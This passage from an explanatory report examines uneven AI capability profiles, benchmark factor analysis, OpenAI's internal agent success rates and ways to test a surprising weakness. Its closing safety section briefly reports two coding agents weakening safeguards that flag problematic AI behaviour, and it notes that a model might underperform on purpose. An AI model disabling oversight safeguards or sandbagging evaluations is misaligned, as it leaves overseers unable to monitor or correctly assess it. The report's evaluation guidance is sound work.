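A strong general factor is also compatible with jagged profiles. Suppose three models score 60, 75 and 90 percent on advanced mathematics and 5, 10 and 15 percent on reading clocks. The two sets of scores correlate perfectly, and a single factor explains all the variation. Yet every model has an inversion, because it does worse on clocks, which people find easier. Factor analysis measures how models differ from one another, so it does not detect a weakness they all share. The skeptics' best examples are often shared weaknesses like this one.

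The choice of tests also matters. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* found almost no correlation (0.04) between HumanEval, a coding test, and MMLU-Pro, a test of difficult general knowledge. The paper's 90 percent figure comes from five tests that don't include MMLU-Pro. The near-zero correlation may be unreliable, because some of the paper's correlations use as few as five models. The *Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation* treats its strong factor partly as a flaw in current testing, because it means many popular benchmarks measure much the same thing. The number of factors is also unsettled. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes a 2023 analysis of 29 models that found separate factors for language modeling, comprehension and reasoning. Comprehension correlated at only 0.43 and 0.51 with the other two.

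A general factor also looks stronger when the sample includes both tiny and very large models, because the large ones are better at nearly everything. Suppose one factor explains 75 percent of the variance in such a sample, and an evaluator then compares a narrower group in which the standard deviation of general ability is a quarter as large. The variance due to the factor falls to a sixteenth. If the remaining variance stays the same, the factor now explains only about 16 percent of the total. *One Capability or Many?* found a dominant factor even among leading models, which suggests the problem is not always this bad. Still, someone choosing between two similar models will learn more from testing them on the job itself than from their general scores.

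Epoch's Capabilities Index, the best-known composite, deliberately assumes that a single number can summarize a model's capabilities. Ho and colleagues note that an analysis of nearly the same data found a second component, which they call "Claudiness" because Claude models often combine strong coding with weak vision and mathematics. Small differences in the index also mean little. Epoch AI gives o1 a score of 142.7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 144.6, but their 90 percent intervals overlap. An index like this is good for following the whole field over several years but a poor guide to whether a particular model can do a particular job.

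### Grouping problems by method

Evaluators may be wrong in their usual practice of sorting mathematics problems by topic, such as algebra or probability, and expecting a weakness in one problem to extend to others on the same topic. Goudarzi, Zamanifard and colleagues (2026), in *Math Reasoning in LLMs is Organized by Approach, Not Topic*, had eight open models solve 3,800 problems. They fed each solution back through the model that wrote it, recorded the activity in each part of the network, and used an algorithm to group similar recordings without giving it the topics.

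Two AI judges found a specific shared method, such as checking a finite list of cases, in 82 and 77 percent of the groups, compared with only 6 and 11 percent of the control groups. Of the 86 groups made from competition problems, only one drew more than 70 percent of its problems from a single topic. When Goudarzi and colleagues grouped the same solutions by their wording, most groups had a single topic, so the network's activity reflects something that the wording does not. When they asked models to solve the same problem by different methods, the group usually changed, while rewording the problem mostly left it unchanged in seven of the eight models. The evidence is indirect, because no person checked the judges and nobody has identified the parts of the network that carry out each method.

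The same team's training experiment, published a month later, is more useful to a forecaster because it measures performance. Goudarzi and colleagues trained five small models on 450 worked solutions at a time, then tested them on a kind of problem they had not trained on. For example, if the test used probability problems solved by finding a quantity that never changes, one version of the model trained on combinatorics problems solved with that method, and another trained on probability problems solved by counting the same collection in two ways. Training on the same method led to higher accuracy than training on the same topic in all 20 comparisons, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. The result held with different topics and methods, with an average advantage of 14.3 points. For one model, Qwen, training on the same topic but a different method lowered accuracy by an average of 6.3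 points.

An AI model wrote these problems, and the team kept only those whose natural solution used the intended method. Ordinary exam problems, which often allow several methods, might show a smaller effect. But the result agrees with the earlier finding that practice on long subtraction helped small models with long addition, while practice on copying did not. An evaluator who finds a failure at long multiplication should therefore check other tasks that require carrying exact values through many steps, such as tracking warehouse stock, before checking geometry.

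### OpenAI's research agents

Most of this evidence comes from tests that researchers designed. In November 2026 OpenAI published *The jagged frontier*, a study of how well coding agents did the work that its own researchers gave them. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main estimates for success without human help:

| Work | March 2026 | October 2026 |
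|---|---|---|
| Tasks that would take a person 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Tasks that would take a person 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Watching training runs for problems | not given | 79% (August to mid-October) |
| Writing code to run and serve models | not given | 25% (August to mid-October) |

Success varied widely by type of work, but these figures don't establish a jagged profile in the strict sense, because they include no human success rates for comparison. People may also find it easier to watch a training run than to write serving code.

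The improvement since March is also hard to interpret because, as OpenAI cautions, researchers may have changed what they delegate. Suppose agents' success rates stayed at 60 percent on easy tasks and 10 percent on hard ones. If the share of easy tasks rose from 26 to 72 percent, overall success would double from 23 to 46 percent without any improvement in the agents. A change that large within one band of task length seems unlikely, but a smaller one could explain part of the gain. OpenAI reported in September that researchers were using agents much more to monitor runs, which agents do well, but were also delegating longer and higher-level tasks, which would push the success rate down.

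According to the September report, an AI classifier judged the outcome of each task and estimated how long a person would have needed, and OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. If a fifth of tasks were uncertain and all of those had failed, a reported success rate of 46 percent would drop to 37 percent when they were included. OpenAI has since updated the method, so this may no longer apply.

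An agent that often fails on its own can also be very useful to people. In the September data, humans intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that the median respondent in a survey of 101 people would give up 40 percent of their team's staff for three months of access to the best agents. Interviewees still criticized the agents' research judgment. The article also cites Anthropic's estimate that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August. That figure is not comparable with OpenAI's 46 percent, because "leading" means doing most of a task under human supervision.

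### Benchmark horizons and horizons at work

Naam compared these internal results with benchmark-based horizons, which were 33 times as long at 80 percent success. Naam estimated the benchmark horizons from the models' scores on Epoch's index, not from METR's own measurements. For the best models on 1 September, that method gives 26.7 hours, which Naam puts at 133 times OpenAI's internal horizon. The ratio implies that OpenAI's agents reach 80 percent success only on tasks of about 12 minutes.

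One can check this roughly by fitting METR's curve to OpenAI's two bands, using 2.8 and 5.7 hours as their midpoints:

| Horizon on OpenAI's tasks | March | October | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% success | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 2.6 times |
| 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3 times |

So Naam's 12 minutes and the claim that the 80 percent horizon has grown slowly are both plausible. But the 80 percent figures lie far below the shortest task in either band, so they are sensitive to small changes in the success rates. If October's success rate on the two-to-four-hour tasks had been 48 percent instead of 46, the 80 percent horizon would have been 26 minutes. The 50 percent horizon is much closer to the data, and it doubled about every five months. That is faster than the seven-month doubling time in METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*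 (2025), but slower than METR's latest estimate.

The two measures also differ in almost every part of the method:

| | METR's horizon | OpenAI's internal estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | a test set that METR chose | whatever researchers delegated that month |
| Human time | mostly measured on people | estimated |
| Success | mostly a fixed scoring rule | a judgment about the outcome |
| Unclear or impossible requests | METR can remove them | may count as failures |

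The last difference alone could have a large effect. If an agent's success on sound tasks follows METR's curve with b = 1, its 80 percent horizon is a quarter of its 50 percent horizon, H. If 15 percent of all requests are impossible to fulfill, the agent must succeed on 94 percent of the sound tasks to succeed on 80 percent overall. It can do that only up to a length of H/16, so its 80 percent horizon is four times shorter even though its capability hasn't changed. Naam lists impossible tasks among the objections to the comparison.

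Estimated times could matter as much, because a job that would take a skilled outsider eight hours may take a researcher who knows the code two.

The two horizons therefore measure different things, and the factor of 33 doesn't measure how wrong the benchmarks are. Naam is right that people shouldn't treat a six-hour benchmark horizon as a guarantee that an agent will complete six-hour jobs in a company unaided. To find out how much of the gap comes from messy work, OpenAI could time people on a random sample of its internal tasks, remove the impossible ones, and run the agents on the rest under METR's rules. If most of the gap remained, it would count strongly against extending benchmark trends to research work.

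### A procedure for testing a weakness

An evaluator who finds a surprisingly low score can work through seven steps, most of them cheap:

1. Report accuracy separately for each length or level of difficulty. An average depends on the mix of items, as Bhatia's 99.9 percent shows, and a slow decline calls for a different forecast from a sudden collapse.
2. Repeat the test. Anyone who trains a model should use several seeds, since identical training scores can hide very different results on longer problems. With a finished model, ten or more attempts at each item will separate unreliable answers from items that the model never solves.
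3. Change the layout but keep the problem. An added zero in front of each number was enough to ruin the sums of Shintani's model, and no amount of testing in one layout would have revealed the reason.
4. Test with and without tools. Most users care about the first result, but the second is the better guide to tasks that no program can do.
5. Score the steps as well as the answers. On a long task, the error rate per step can fall by half while the share of correct answers stays near zero.
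6. Read a random sample of the wrong answers. Shifted columns, missed carries and answers that stop early have different remedies but get the same score. This also catches mistakes in the answer key.
7. After a fix, retest on fresh items and on the old ones. A developer may have fixed only the published examples, or damaged something that used to work.

Fresh items have to differ in structure from the old ones. The lookup table got a perfect score on Shintani's randomly chosen sums, but it got none right when the held-out sums were the ones with long runs of carries.

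### An invented example

The model, scores and dates in this example are all invented. A company wants to know whether a language model can keep accounts. The task is to read a list of payments and report the final balance of every account, and an answer counts only if every balance is right. The evaluator compares the model with accounting students:

| Task | Model | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 92% | 15% |
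| Repairing software | 81% | 30% |
| Ledger with 200 entries | 20% | 85% |

The ledger forms an inversion with each of the other tasks. A skeptic might conclude that the model cannot follow a simple procedure, and someone who extends trends might ignore the result. The evaluator tests ledgers of different lengths instead:

| Entries | Original layout | Numbered rows | Prediction from 1.5 errors per 1,000 entries |
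|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 96% | 96% | 96% |
| 50 | 93% | 93% | 93% |
| 100 | 86% | 86% | 86% |
| 200 | 20% | 72% | 74% |

Up to 100 entries, the results match a constant rate of 1.5 errors per 1,000 entries. That rate predicts a score of 74 percent at 200 entries, so it doesn't explain the 20 percent score in the original layout. The evaluator reads 40 wrong answers and finds that the model skipped a block of rows in 33 of them. Numbering the rows raises the score to 72 percent, and fresh ledgers with new names and amounts give nearly the same result. Over ten attempts at each ledger, the model gets almost every one right sometimes and wrong sometimes. When allowed to write and run a program, the model gets 98 percent of ledgers right even with 400 entries.

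The model therefore has the ability, but the layout prevents it from using that ability on long ledgers, and occasional slips make it unreliable on all ledgers. The evaluator expects it to get about 55 percent of 400-entry ledgers right when the rows are numbered and it has no tools.

The company also asks whether a new model in a year will get at least 80 percent of 400-entry ledgers right. That requires no more than 0.56 errors per 1,000 entries. Earlier models from the same developer made 6 errors per 1,000 a year ago and 3 six months ago, so the rate has halved every six months. If that continues, the rate in a year will be about 0.38, and the model will get 86 percent of the ledgers right. If the rate halves only once, the score will be 74 percent, below the target. Because the trend rests on just three data points, the evaluator puts the chance of success at 65 percent.

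The original layout has no such trend because performance there collapses. The evaluator finds that developers fixed four of ten similar layout failures in older models within a year. The new model would need both the layout fix and the lower error rate, so if the two are independent, the chance is 0.4 × 0.65, or about 26 percent.

| Conditions in one year | Chance of at least 80% on 400-entry ledgers |
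|---|---|
| Numbered rows, no tools | 65% |
| Original layout, no tools | 26% |
| Either layout, with code | 95% |

These results give the evaluator a reason to test the model on other jobs that require keeping its place in a long unnumbered list, such as comparing two versions of a contract. They give little reason to change a forecast about competition mathematics. The scores also don't show whether the model would notice a fraudulent payment, because no ledger in the test contained one.

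### Safety and deployment

A low score on an easy task does not show that a system is too weak to be dangerous. A system with an uneven profile may fail at the easy task and succeed at a harder one that could cause harm. The score may also reflect poor elicitation, and someone with more time, better prompts or a code tool may get much further than the evaluator did. A model could also score low by deliberately underperforming, and the seven steps would not reliably detect this.

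High scores don't establish that a system is safe to run unsupervised either. An agent that succeeds on 99 percent of tasks and handles 1,000 a day fails ten times a day. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm each failure does and whether anyone notices it in time. The profile includes neither. Even with its code tool, the invented model would produce eight wrong ledgers in every 400 that look like the correct ones.

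An agent's results with human help do not carry over to work without it. Someone who saw only that OpenAI's agents had completed many long tasks could miss how often a person had stepped in. Results also may not carry over when an agent moves to another company, where the tasks, documents and reviewers are all different.

Tests of ability also don't measure what a system will do without being asked. OpenAI said that two of its internal coding agents weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behavior, EconoTimes reports. Evaluators could not predict that from a table of success rates by task length, and an agent that improved at every task in the table might also get better at disabling safeguards. Evaluators need separate tests that give the agent both an opportunity and a reason to do something its users would not want.
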